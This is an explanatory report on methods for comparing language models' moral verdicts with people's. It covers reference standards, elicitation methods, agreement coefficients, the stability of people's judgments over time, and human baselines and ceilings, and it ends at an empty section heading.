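# Measuring the disagreement that remains between AI models' moral judgments and people's

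## What is compared when a model's moral verdicts are set against people's

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions, including moral ones. If someone describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was in the wrong, the model will reply. Researchers can put the same quarrel to a group of people and compare the answers. This has become the usual way to study moral judgment in such models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 of them scored models against some reference standard, which might come from crowd workers or experts. The comparison is complicated because people disagree with one another, and because both "what people judge" and "what the model judges" can mean several things.

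### One dilemma and a hundred verdicts

Much of the material comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a section of the internet forum Reddit. People there describe something they did, or might do, and readers vote in the comments that the writer, the other party, everybody or nobody is in the wrong, or that they need more information. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, collected 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 votes. In one, the writer shut the door on an insurance salesperson before the salesperson could speak, and all seven readers who voted put the salesperson in the wrong, though other stories divide readers.

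In an invented story of the second sort, a woman has a free Saturday and her sister asks her to look after the children. She refuses because she wants the day to herself. Of 100 people who read the story, 70 judge the refusal acceptable and 30 judge it wrong. The story is an *item*, a single case that people and models judge, and each judgment is a *verdict*. The *consensus level* is the share of people who give the most common verdict, here 0.70. With two possible verdicts, it runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity). *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sorts real forum dilemmas on this same scale.

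To score a model, a researcher must first turn the hundred verdicts into a *reference*, the human data that the model's answer has to match. The simplest reference is the majority verdict, "acceptable", which ignores the 30 dissenters. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reference in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, with three human annotators for each item. Majority verdicts from such small panels are unreliable. If a researcher draws three people at random from a population split 70 to 30, their majority verdict will differ from the population's about 22% of the time.

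Another possible reference is the average. If "acceptable" counts as 0 and "wrong" as 10, the average of the hundred verdicts is 3. A model that answers 3 matches this average exactly, although none of the hundred people gave that answer. The average reflects some of the disagreement, but ambiguously, because it would also be 3 if all hundred people had thought the refusal slightly wrong and answered 3.

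The third reference is the whole *verdict distribution*, the shares of people who give each verdict, here 0.70 and 0.30. Lourie and colleagues labeled each story with the verdict that got the most votes, but they also kept the full tally and had models predict it, arguing that moral ambiguity is a real feature of communities. The *total variation distance* is a common measure of how far a model's distribution is from this reference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each verdict, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no verdicts in common.

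Suppose a model answers "acceptable" every time. It always matches the majority verdict, but its distance from the distribution of people's verdicts is ½(|1.00 − 0.70| + |0 − 0.30|) = 0.30, compared with 0.20 for a coin toss. The table compares this model with three other imaginary ones judging the same item.

| How the model answers | Matches the majority verdict | Matches a random person | Distance from the verdict distribution |
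|---|---|---|---|
| Always "acceptable" | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| "Acceptable" 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| "Acceptable" half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Always "wrong" | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |

When people split unevenly on a case, a model that gives each verdict as often as people do will predict any one person's verdict less accurately than a model that always gives the majority verdict. So the claim that a model "agrees with people" has no definite meaning until we know which human judgments it is compared with and how agreement is measured.

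### Ways of getting a verdict from a model

In these comparisons, each person usually gives one verdict on an item, but researchers can ask a model for as many as they want. They can also measure the model's leanings without collecting any answers.

The simplest method is to ask the model once and record its answer. Machidon and colleagues did this, and it works when the reference is the majority human verdict, but one answer doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way again. Models choose their words partly by chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called *temperature*, so repeated sampling can show how often a model gives each answer. Russo and colleagues asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts on it, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model and from people. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating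 Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, drew 20 replies for each scenario. They told the models to answer in free prose and commit to one course of action, then had another model classify each reply as one of two actions. Samples of this size are noisy. If a model says "acceptable" with a probability of 0.70, the share in 20 answers will differ from 0.70 by about 0.08 on average.

A researcher can also get a kind of verdict distribution without sampling. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If the prompt offers A for "acceptable" and B for "wrong", the researcher can use the probabilities of those two letters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) divides the probability of each answer letter by the sum over all of them. If A has a probability of 0.72 and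 B has 0.08, the model counts as 90 percent for "acceptable". This calculation ignores the remaining 0.20, which may matter. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "As an AI model I cannot", where the first token is neither a yes nor a no.

Finally, one can ask the model to write down the percentages. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this with assistant models in *SimBench*, whose 20 datasets include moral dilemmas. For every assistant model they tested both ways, the stated percentages were closer to the human data than the token probabilities were.

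These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to reproduce the distribution of answers that various groups of people had given to questions about politics, culture and books. GPT-4 was off by 0.229 in total variation when it stated percentages, by 0.278 when it wrote out a string of 30 sample answers, and by 0.550 when the researchers read its token probabilities. A guess that spreads the answers evenly over the options was off by 0.363, so GPT-4 did much better than that guess with the first two methods and much worse with the third.

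Those models are old, but newer ones show the same mismatch. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the distributions models stated with those built from repeated prompts. The stated ones tended to be more accurate, though the two methods ranked models broadly similarly. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), Arabi, Smith and Yadav told a small model that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one toss. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Larger models without special training did no better across the distributions in the paper's test. The coin task required no knowledge of people, and the prompt contained the right answer. A model whose sampled moral verdicts are far from people's may therefore still have information about how people judge.

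Even with the method fixed, presentation affects a model's verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) held the underlying conflict constant while varying how the story was told and how the model had to answer. It reports that the answering procedure affected the verdict, in many cases changing whether the narrator was blamed. A measured difference between a model's verdicts and people's therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

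### The model's own verdict and its forecast of other people's

Studies are also often compared without distinguishing between two kinds of question. An *own-verdict question* is about what the model itself judges to be right. Russo and colleagues told the model that it was an impartial moral evaluator and had it decide whether the main actor's behaviour was acceptable. A *forecast question* is about how people would judge. Hu and colleagues told the model that it was a group of people with certain shared characteristics, then instructed it: "Estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option."

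A person can answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent. One of the 30 who condemned the refusal to babysit might add that most people would probably let it pass. Similarly, a model may answer "acceptable" every time and also estimate that 70 people in 100 would agree. Its forecast is then perfect, while its own verdicts have a total variation distance of 0.30 from people's. Papers can report both results as the distance between "the model" and "people", so a reader who compares them can easily mistake a change of question for a contradiction or an improvement. The questions are easy to confuse because they tend to come with different methods. Stated percentages are usually forecasts, and repeated samples are often the model's own verdicts.

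Some prompts fall in between. Russo and colleagues also had models answer as a Reddit user of a specified age and gender. This is a sort of role play in which the model gives a single verdict, but as somebody else.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much a model's answers can change with the question. It tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, varying the crime from minor to critical and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. When asked whether it is right to report the crime, the models answered yes almost regardless of the relationship, with a median rate above 0.9 for every model. When asked whether people do report it, they answered yes much less often, and the rate fell as the relationship grew closer. When asked "Do you report it", they gave answers similar to those about what is right. The second question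 asks for a forecast of conduct, not of verdicts, since plenty of people might think it right to report a brother and still keep quiet. To get a forecast of verdicts, a researcher would have to ask whether people *think* it right to report him. The experiment still shows that a model has no single "moral judgment" on a scenario, because its answer depends on which question the researcher chooses.

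The choice also depends on the kind of model. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions in a particular way. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models and collected stated percentages from post-trained ones, because they considered each method the best suited to that type of model. This is reasonable, but any difference they find between the two types comes partly from the difference in method.

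### A description of judgments

None of this settles whether the woman was wrong to refuse, since seventy people out of a hundred can be mistaken. Lourie and colleagues place their work in *descriptive ethics*, which studies the moral judgments people make, rather than *prescriptive ethics*, which concerns the judgments they ought to make. It is easy to slip from the first into the second. Delphi, an early model trained on a large bank of people's moral judgments, drew criticism because its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment and not just as a representation of the data, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

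Later researchers have been more guarded. Machidon and colleagues treat their majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant should give advice in proportion to how many people hold each opinion.

Snoswell and colleagues go further, arguing that the field should give up ground truth in most moral evaluation. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems of any complexity, so any single standard has to come from combining conflicting judgments. Different ways of combining them give different results, and they see no way to choose among these methods. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, consistent and backed by adequate reasons. This is a strong objection to treating agreement with people as moral correctness. It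 is a weaker objection to the descriptive project, which needs only the claim that people judged as they did. But the problem of combining judgments applies there too, because the same 70 and 30 verdicts gave three references and we can't choose among them from the verdicts alone.

### The residual gap

A model can fall short of a perfect score because it predicts people's verdicts poorly or because people disagree with each other. Suppose that every item in a test divides people 70 to 30, and that the score is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches that of one random person. The best strategy is to give the more common verdict every time, which fails to match the other 30 percent of people, so no predictor can score above 70 percent. This limit is the *human ceiling*, the best score that any predictor could reach against a given reference. Researchers have to estimate it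 on real data because the true shares are unknown and the panels are often small.

If a model scores 62 percent, it falls 38 points short of a perfect score, but disagreement among people accounts for 30 of those points. The other 8 are the *residual gap*, which is the difference between a model's score and the human ceiling for the same measure and data. The measure and data must match because the ceiling depends on what the model is compared with. If the reference were the majority verdict of a very large panel, the ceiling on these same items would be close to 100 percent, and a model could score near one ceiling and far below the other.

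Two questions arise about the models people actually use. The first is how large the residual gap is on each measure and for each kind of question. The second is whether the gap shrinks as models improve until only human disagreement is left, or whether something else, possibly post-training itself, keeps it from shrinking that far. Whether any particular difference from people should count as an error is a third, separate question. All three depend on how much people really disagree, which the invented example stipulated.

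## How far people agree with one another and with themselves

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of human agreement is *pairwise agreement*, the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on an item. In the babysitting example, where 70 percent of people find the refusal acceptable, two people both accept it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both condemn it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Pairwise agreement is therefore 0.58, lower than the consensus level of 0.70. Averaging pairwise agreement over all items gives one figure for the whole test.

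High pairwise agreement doesn't always mean that people recognize the same acts as wrong. Suppose two people each call 95 percent of acts acceptable and choose the other 5 percent by lottery. They will still agree on about 90 percent of items. Agreement coefficients correct for this with a common formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that would arise if the judges' verdicts were unrelated to the items. The coefficient is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

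The usual coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. *Cohen's kappa* is for two judges and bases the estimate on how often each judge gives each verdict. If one accepts 80 percent of acts and the other 60 percent, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. *Fleiss' kappa* works for larger panels, whose members can change from item to item. It averages the agreement of all pairs of judges on each item and estimates chance agreement from all verdicts pooled. For the same two judges, the pooled share of "acceptable" is 0.70, so expected agreement is 0.58. *Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), which is the same formula rearranged. It can be calculated when some verdicts are missing, and on a rating scale it can count a difference of one point as smaller than a difference of five.

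The table shows two judges who each assess the same two invented sets of 100 items. When they disagree, each judge is stricter in half of the cases.

| Set of items | Both "acceptable" | Judges differ | Both "wrong" | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Mostly acceptable | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

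Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa coincide here because both judges use each verdict equally often, and Krippendorff's alpha gives the same values to two decimals.

### When one verdict dominates

The judges in the table agree equally often on both sets, but kappa drops from 0.80 on the first to just below zero on the second because of the *prevalence problem*. Nearly all the verdicts on the second set are "acceptable", so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.905, and ten mismatches are enough to bring the observed agreement below that.

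An extreme case comes from *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of requests that would lead professionals such as notaries and nurses to breach their codes of ethics. When specialists rated how plausible each request was for the profession, one label took 98.2 percent of the ratings. Kappa was 0.000, although even the two specialists who agreed least gave the same label 94.9 percent of the time. The same thing would happen with moral judgments of acts that almost everyone condemns. Cohen's kappa is exactly zero whenever one judge gives the same verdict to every item and the other doesn't, so a model that calls every act acceptable will score zero against anyone who condemns even one.

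Anichkov and colleagues therefore relied on *Gwet's AC1*, which keeps kappa's formula but assumes that chance agreement is low when one verdict dominates. With two verdicts, its expected agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of one of them. For the second row of the table, this is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89, compared with an AC1 of 0.80 for the first row. They chose AC1 before collecting any ratings and reported kappa alongside it. This was sensible, since choosing between 0.89 and −0.05 after seeing the data would have let them support very different conclusions.

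The low kappa is more than an artefact, though. On the second set, each judge condemned five acts but they never condemned the same one, so there is no sign that they can pick out the same wrongs. Still, either judge's verdict would usually predict the other's. Pairwise agreement is more useful for judging how often a model matches a person, because it is in the same units. A coefficient such as kappa helps show whether the matches come from telling cases apart. Both measures depend on the mix of items, so neither can be carried over from one test to another.

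### The same person a week later

Two people may disagree partly because each would answer differently on another day. To measure this variation, researchers ask the same person about the same case more than once.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas, in which somebody can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious. Forty-nine percent of the ratings changed, by almost two points on average. About half of these were changes of degree only, but 14 percent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse (8 to 20 percent, depending on the dilemma). Another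 11 percent moved onto or off the midpoint, which stood for "neither". More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

Some people may have changed their verdicts because they thought more about the dilemma during the week, not because they made a mistake. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing 241 of the participants back for a third session. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma. Questionnaires measuring open-mindedness and reflectiveness predicted changes weakly or not at all. People who had changed a rating once were also more likely to change it again, which the paper treats as evidence that changes didn't last. This is weaker evidence than the self-reports, because people with no firm view would also keep changing their ratings, and the result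 doesn't show how many of the new verdicts lasted.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five, with the items of two general moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures.

The same person's choice of who should receive a kidney can also vary. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as years of life to be gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. The researchers repeated six of the pairs, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the features. The larger of the two studies included 52 people in its analysis. They departed from their own usual choice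 at most 1 percent of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 percent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These percentages measure how often a person departs from their usual choice, whereas the 14 percent of reversals in the sacrificial dilemmas measures how often a person's answers differ between two occasions. A person who departs from their usual choice 14 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The average is lower because participants varied in their consistency. Based on the means and standard deviations that Boerstler and colleagues report, the same person's answers to the controversial pairs would differ on two occasions an estimated 17 to 20 percent of the time. Two different people's answers would differ about 40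 to 50 percent of the time. So people disagreed with themselves roughly two-fifths as often as they disagreed with one another. This estimate is rough and comes from a small group judging cases selected to divide opinion, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent disagreement between people is inconsistency within each person.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same team, followed 404 people through three to five sessions. They changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, a similar range, and did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. Simple statistical models fitted to each person's choices in each session showed that some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Relying on fewer features could mean that people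 were working out what they thought or just getting tired, and the researchers argue that you can't tell which from choices alone. The instability also makes people harder to predict. Predictors trained separately on each participant's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

All of these studies kept the content of the cases fixed. People's verdicts can also change when the same case is described differently, as models' verdicts do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of reframing on the same individuals and concluded that the results strengthen the argument that some moral judgments are unreliable. The retest figures don't include this variation.

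### Why people in one pool disagree

Researchers usually recruit their judges, or *annotators*, from a single pool, such as the users of one crowdsourcing site. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, multiple valid interpretations and inconsistent annotators as possible causes of low agreement in a pool. The agreement coefficient does not distinguish between these causes. For moral verdicts, it helps to separate careless answers, different readings of an incomplete case description, and differences in values.

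Of the reasons people's answers vary, carelessness is the easiest to detect. As a check, Boerstler and colleagues included patients whose lives the transplant would shorten by years, and they discarded every session in which a participant chose badly on one of these. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 183 of 1,410 people failed at least one check. The uncontroversial kidney pairs provide a further test. At most 0.8 percent of choices on them went to the less favoured patient. About half of any random picks would have gone to that patient, so random picking can't account for more than about 1.6 percent of choices. The same people split 53 to 47 on one of the controversial pairs. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, the opposite of what one would expect from inattention. However, these were screened volunteers who completed at least 300 responses, and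 the verdicts of an unscreened crowd may contain far more noise.

Different readings of a story are harder to identify. The babysitting story doesn't mention whether the sister has an emergency, or whether she asks for the same favour every weekend. Some of the 30 people who condemn the refusal may be imagining a hospital appointment, and they might agree with the other 70 about every principle involved. Researchers could test this directly by asking people what they had assumed, or by adding the missing fact and seeing whether the split narrows, but the retest studies did neither. The kidney studies limit the problem by listing the facts about each patient, and opinion still divided almost evenly. Even so, one participant could treat a patient's obesity as a sign that the transplant may fail, while another treats it as a reason to blame the patient.

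TenetBench measures agreement when people are given the same rule to apply. Three specialists read a clause from a professional code and a text written by an AI model, then judged whether the text conflicted with the clause. All three gave the same answer on 75 percent of the 1,860 texts, and AC1 for the three pairs of specialists ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. The specialists did not have to decide whether the clause was a good one, so most of their disagreement was probably about how to read the clause or the text, although their values could also have influenced their reading.

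If people really differ in their values, each person's verdicts should follow a stable pattern. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a model to each participant's choices and using it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of two different people matched on 73 percent of pairs on average, and models of the same person in two different sessions matched on 80 percent. For artificial participants who followed one rule perfectly, the figure was 89 percent, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to a limited number of choices. People do seem to have distinct priorities, but by this measure they are only modestly more consistent with themselves than with others. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to more data.

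Another approach is to test whether knowing who the annotators are helps predict how much they will disagree. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) trained a language model to make this prediction with and without information such as the annotators' age, ethnicity and education. One of their datasets was Social Chemistry 101, a collection of rules of thumb such as "It is good to be patient". Its annotators had estimated how many people would agree with each rule, so their disagreements are about public opinion and only indirectly about morality.

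For these rules, adding one annotator's details at a time cut the mean squared error from 0.056 to 0.009 but slightly lowered a second score, which is based on sorting rules by level of disagreement. Giving the model the whole panel's details at once made both scores worse. Wan and colleagues note that the one-at-a-time format also repeats every text once per annotator, which may explain part of the gain.

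They then replaced the real annotators with 140 invented combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. For most rules the predicted disagreement hardly changed, which they interpret as a sign that the rule itself is controversial. An exception was the rule that it is understandable to want to spend holidays with family. The real panel had been split on it, with a disagreement score of 0.5, but the model predicted 0.04 across the invented annotators, which suggests that the panel was unrepresentative. The prediction isn't strong evidence about actual people, though, because 89 percent of the dataset's annotators were white and the model had little data on most of the other profiles.

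### Other pools, languages and countries

Disagreement within one pool reflects only the kinds of people in it. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101 to examine which people models resemble. For each rule, 11 models and 50 annotators from a pool of 100 US residents chose one of five answers, ranging from "<1%" to ">90%". The researchers then counted how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

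For all 11 models, the closest age group was under 40. The closest income group was $75,000 to $100,000 for 8 of them and the lowest, under $30,000, for the other 3. Every model was also closest to people who had never married and had no children. Sample size could explain some of this, because the most common answer in a small group is less reliable, which tends to increase the group's distance from any model, and the unmarried and the childless were the largest groups in their categories. It can't explain the results for income or for the youngest adults, because those groups weren't the largest. But only 15 annotators were in the $75,000 to $100,000 bracket and 26 were under 30, and the paper reports no significance tests. The models date from 2024, and the task was again a forecast, so a model that gives the same answers as young adults doesn't necessarily share their values.

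The human annotators in this dataset had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, which means no agreement beyond chance. The models agreed with one another a little more, with an alpha of 0.109 to 0.155 depending on the prompt. Because of the prevalence problem, alpha can be near zero at quite different levels of raw agreement, so the human result doesn't show that the annotators disagreed about most of the rules.

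Recruiting different people can change the human labels used as a reference. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the labels that ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts gave to the same items. The labels were preferences between two AI-written answers, not moral verdicts, but the problem is the same. Each item had two annotators from each pool. Jha concentrated on the 2,885 items where both pairs were unanimous, so no rule was needed to resolve disagreements within a pair. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6 percent of these items, counting "tie" as a label, and on 9.2 percent the two pools preferred opposite answers.

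Chance must have produced some of the differences between the experts and the crowdworkers, because only two people from each pool judged an item, and the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time. If opinion on an item divides 70 to 30, two pairs drawn from the *same* population will contradict each other in about 26 percent of the cases where both pairs are unanimous. Comparing two pairs of experts would show how much of the difference is due to chance. There is also some evidence of a systematic difference, since all three AI models that Jha used as judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A model that agrees with one set of people 54 percent of the time may therefore agree with another set only 47 percent of the time.

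An average can hide these changes. Jha ranked the six models that had written the answers using each set of labels, and the two rankings were identical. However, Jha estimates that changing the pool would alter a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. Even when the ranking is stable, the labels on individual items may still differ, and researchers compare a model's moral verdicts with people's on individual items.

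Both the model's verdicts and the human reference can change with language and country. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin et al., 2024) put dilemmas to models in many languages. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models' judgments aligned well with people's in some languages and poorly in others. A poor match in one language could arise because the model answers differently in that language, or because its answers stay the same across languages while that language's speakers judge differently from other people.

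Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested only models, not people. Six models rated the acceptability of acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Powdthavee hypothesised that a model prompted in the language of a country with weak institutions would be more lenient about getting around them. The first study named the institutions explicitly and found no such effect. The second study left the institutional details vague, and the ratings then varied more between languages than they did for ordinary interpersonal dilemmas. The main planned comparison, between vague and explicit wording, wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.086), and neither was the link across all nine languages between the models' ratings and the quality of countries' institutions. The variation was also small, with a standard deviation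 between languages of 0.04 to 0.34 on a five-point scale for the vaguely worded cases. Powdthavee measured differences between countries using indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom, so the results don't show whether the models' ratings moved towards those of the people who speak each language.

"Human disagreement" covers several quantities, and the relevant one depends on what a model is supposed to match. A person's consistency limits how well a model can predict their next verdict, and disagreement within a pool limits how often it can match a random member. Neither limit applies to people outside the pool. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators in one country accept the refusal to babysit and only 40 percent in another do. A model that always answers "acceptable" reaches the human limit of 70 percent in the first country. In the second, it matches a random annotator only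 40 percent of the time, while always answering "wrong" would match 60 percent of the time. If a researcher merges the two groups in equal numbers, no single answer can match more than 55 percent of the annotators, and the model again appears to have reached the human limit.

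## The best score that human disagreement allows

No model can match everyone when people disagree, so researchers often compare its score with the *human baseline*, the score a typical person gets when compared with other people in the same way. The human ceiling, the best score that the disagreement allows, is usually higher, so a model that reaches the baseline can usually still improve.

On an item that splits people 70 to 30, the baseline is 58 percent, the rate at which two randomly chosen people agree. The ceiling is 70 percent, which a predictor reaches by always giving the majority verdict. It does better than the average person because 30 percent of people hold the minority view, and they agree with only 30 percent of the others.

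With two possible verdicts and a consensus level of *c*, the baseline is *c*² + (1 − *c*)² and the ceiling is *c*. The difference, (1 − *c*)(2*c* − 1), is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when the consensus level is 0.75. A model can therefore score higher than the typical person on every divided item in a test and still fall short of the ceiling.

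Both figures depend on the reference. If the reference is the majority verdict of a small panel, even a predictor that predicts exactly how the population divides is marked wrong on every item where the panel's majority differs from the population's.

| Reference for items split 70 to 30 | Typical person's score | Perfect predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 58% | 70% |
| Majority of three people | 61% | 78% |
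| Majority of five people | 63% | 84% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 70% | 100% |

A model that scored 75 percent would be above the ceiling in the first row, which could only happen by luck. It would be close to the ceiling in the second row and only a little better than a typical person in the last.

### Scoring against individuals or against their majority

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends the first row for most purposes, which means scoring the model against each person separately and then averaging the scores. The paper argues for this method when a task lacks at least one of two properties. The first, *objectivity*, means that each item has a correct answer and disagreement is just noise. The second, *equanimity*, means that a mistake does the same harm whether the item is obvious or borderline.

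When the aim is to describe how people judge, the lack of an objective standard is deliberate. Scoring a model against individuals' judgments penalizes errors more heavily on cases where more people agree. A model that contradicts a 90 percent majority matches 10 percent of people instead of 90, so it loses 80 percentage points on that item. A model that contradicts a 60 percent majority loses only 20. Scoring against the majority verdict treats these two errors as equal.

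The problem is harder for someone who thinks that moral questions have correct answers and that people's verdicts are fallible evidence about them. Resnick and colleagues prove that if the truth is objective but unavailable, and all errors are equally bad, no finite panel is guaranteed to give a model the score it would get against the truth. Adding people can even make the result worse, because a single rater may rank two models correctly when a panel of three ranks them in the wrong order.

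Suppose that human labels are right on 90 percent of items. A model that is always right will score 90 percent against them. A model that is right on only 80 percent of items will get the same score if it repeats every human mistake, because it then differs from the labels only on the 10 percent of items where it alone is wrong. On these assumptions, agreement with people can't distinguish a model with better moral judgment from one that shares people's errors.

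### The ceiling on a correlation

When people rate how wrong an act is, researchers often correlate the model's ratings with the average human ratings. An average over a few people depends partly on who happened to answer. We can write it as *Y* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the average that the whole population would give and *E* is the error from asking only a few people. A perfect predictor gives *T* for every item. Because *E* is unrelated to *T*, the predictor's correlation with the observed averages is

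√(Var(*T*) / Var(*Y*)).

The ratio under the root is the *reliability* of the averages, the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items. Reliability grows with the number of raters, *k*, according to the Spearman-Brown formula:

*R*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rater, the correlation between two randomly chosen people's ratings. If *r* is 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the ceiling is √0.67, or about 0.82. With ten raters, the reliability is 4 / 4.6 = 0.87 and the ceiling is about 0.93.

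The usual baseline for correlations is the *leave-one-rater-out* correlation. Researchers correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then average those correlations. In the same example, this gives 0.48 for a panel of three and 0.59 for a panel of ten. The baseline can't exceed √0.4, or 0.63, however large the panel, because each person's own ratings are still noisy. A model with a correlation of 0.75 against ten-person averages would be far above the baseline but far below the ceiling.

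Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, judged 16 models against both figures. People had rated how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person with phrases such as "a defined jawline". Wan and colleagues calculated the ceiling as the square root of the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates reliability by comparing the variation between items with the variation between raters of the same item. They treat both figures as suggesting ceilings, but the leave-one-rater-out correlation only describes how well a typical person agrees with the other raters, and a good model can exceed it. Reliability was highest for the ratings about women and lowest for those about non-binary people, so the three sets of ratings have different ceilings.

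The Spearman-Brown formula and the usual form of the intraclass correlation assume that every item has the same number of ratings. In forum data, the number varies widely. The median story in the collection by Lourie and colleagues has eight votes, and some stories have thousands more than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling without this assumption. It divides the variance of each item's ratings by the number of raters to get the error variance of that item's average. It then subtracts the mean of these error variances from Var(*Y*) to estimate Var(*T*).

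This estimate can be checked because the square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels. To test this, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets in half. The predicted and actual correlations matched to two decimal places for the films (0.73), the songs (0.50) and one set of speech recordings (0.80). For a second set of speech recordings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual one was 0.30. For the films, which had between 5 and 583 ratings each, the intraclass correlation gave 0.90, which was much too high. Cumlin recommends using at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

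The mix of items also affects the ceiling. In one of Cumlin's examples, a model that predicts speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings overall but only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was also lower for those recordings, at 0.70 instead of 0.95, so the model's errors explain only part of the drop. A moral test that contained only serious crimes could also have a lower ceiling, because noise makes up more of the variation when the true averages hardly differ between items. In the ten-rater example, cutting Var(*T*) to a quarter lowers the ceiling from 0.93 to 0.79.

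Some researchers also correct for noise in the model. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. The average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.50. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a reliability of 0.67 for the whole group, which gives a ceiling of 0.82. The researchers then trained each of six image models ten times, and predictions from different versions of the same model correlated at 0.81 to 0.91. Taking the square root of the human reliability times the model's reliability lowered the ceiling to between 0.74 and 0.78.

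A language model that answers each item only once has the same problem, since its next answer might be different. The correction helps show whether the model's underlying leaning follows people's, but it shrinks the gap without making the model any better at predicting people. It shouldn't be part of the human ceiling, which limits every predictor, including those with no noise of their own. Researchers can largely avoid the issue by averaging many of the model's answers to the same item.

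### Separating human disagreement from the model's error

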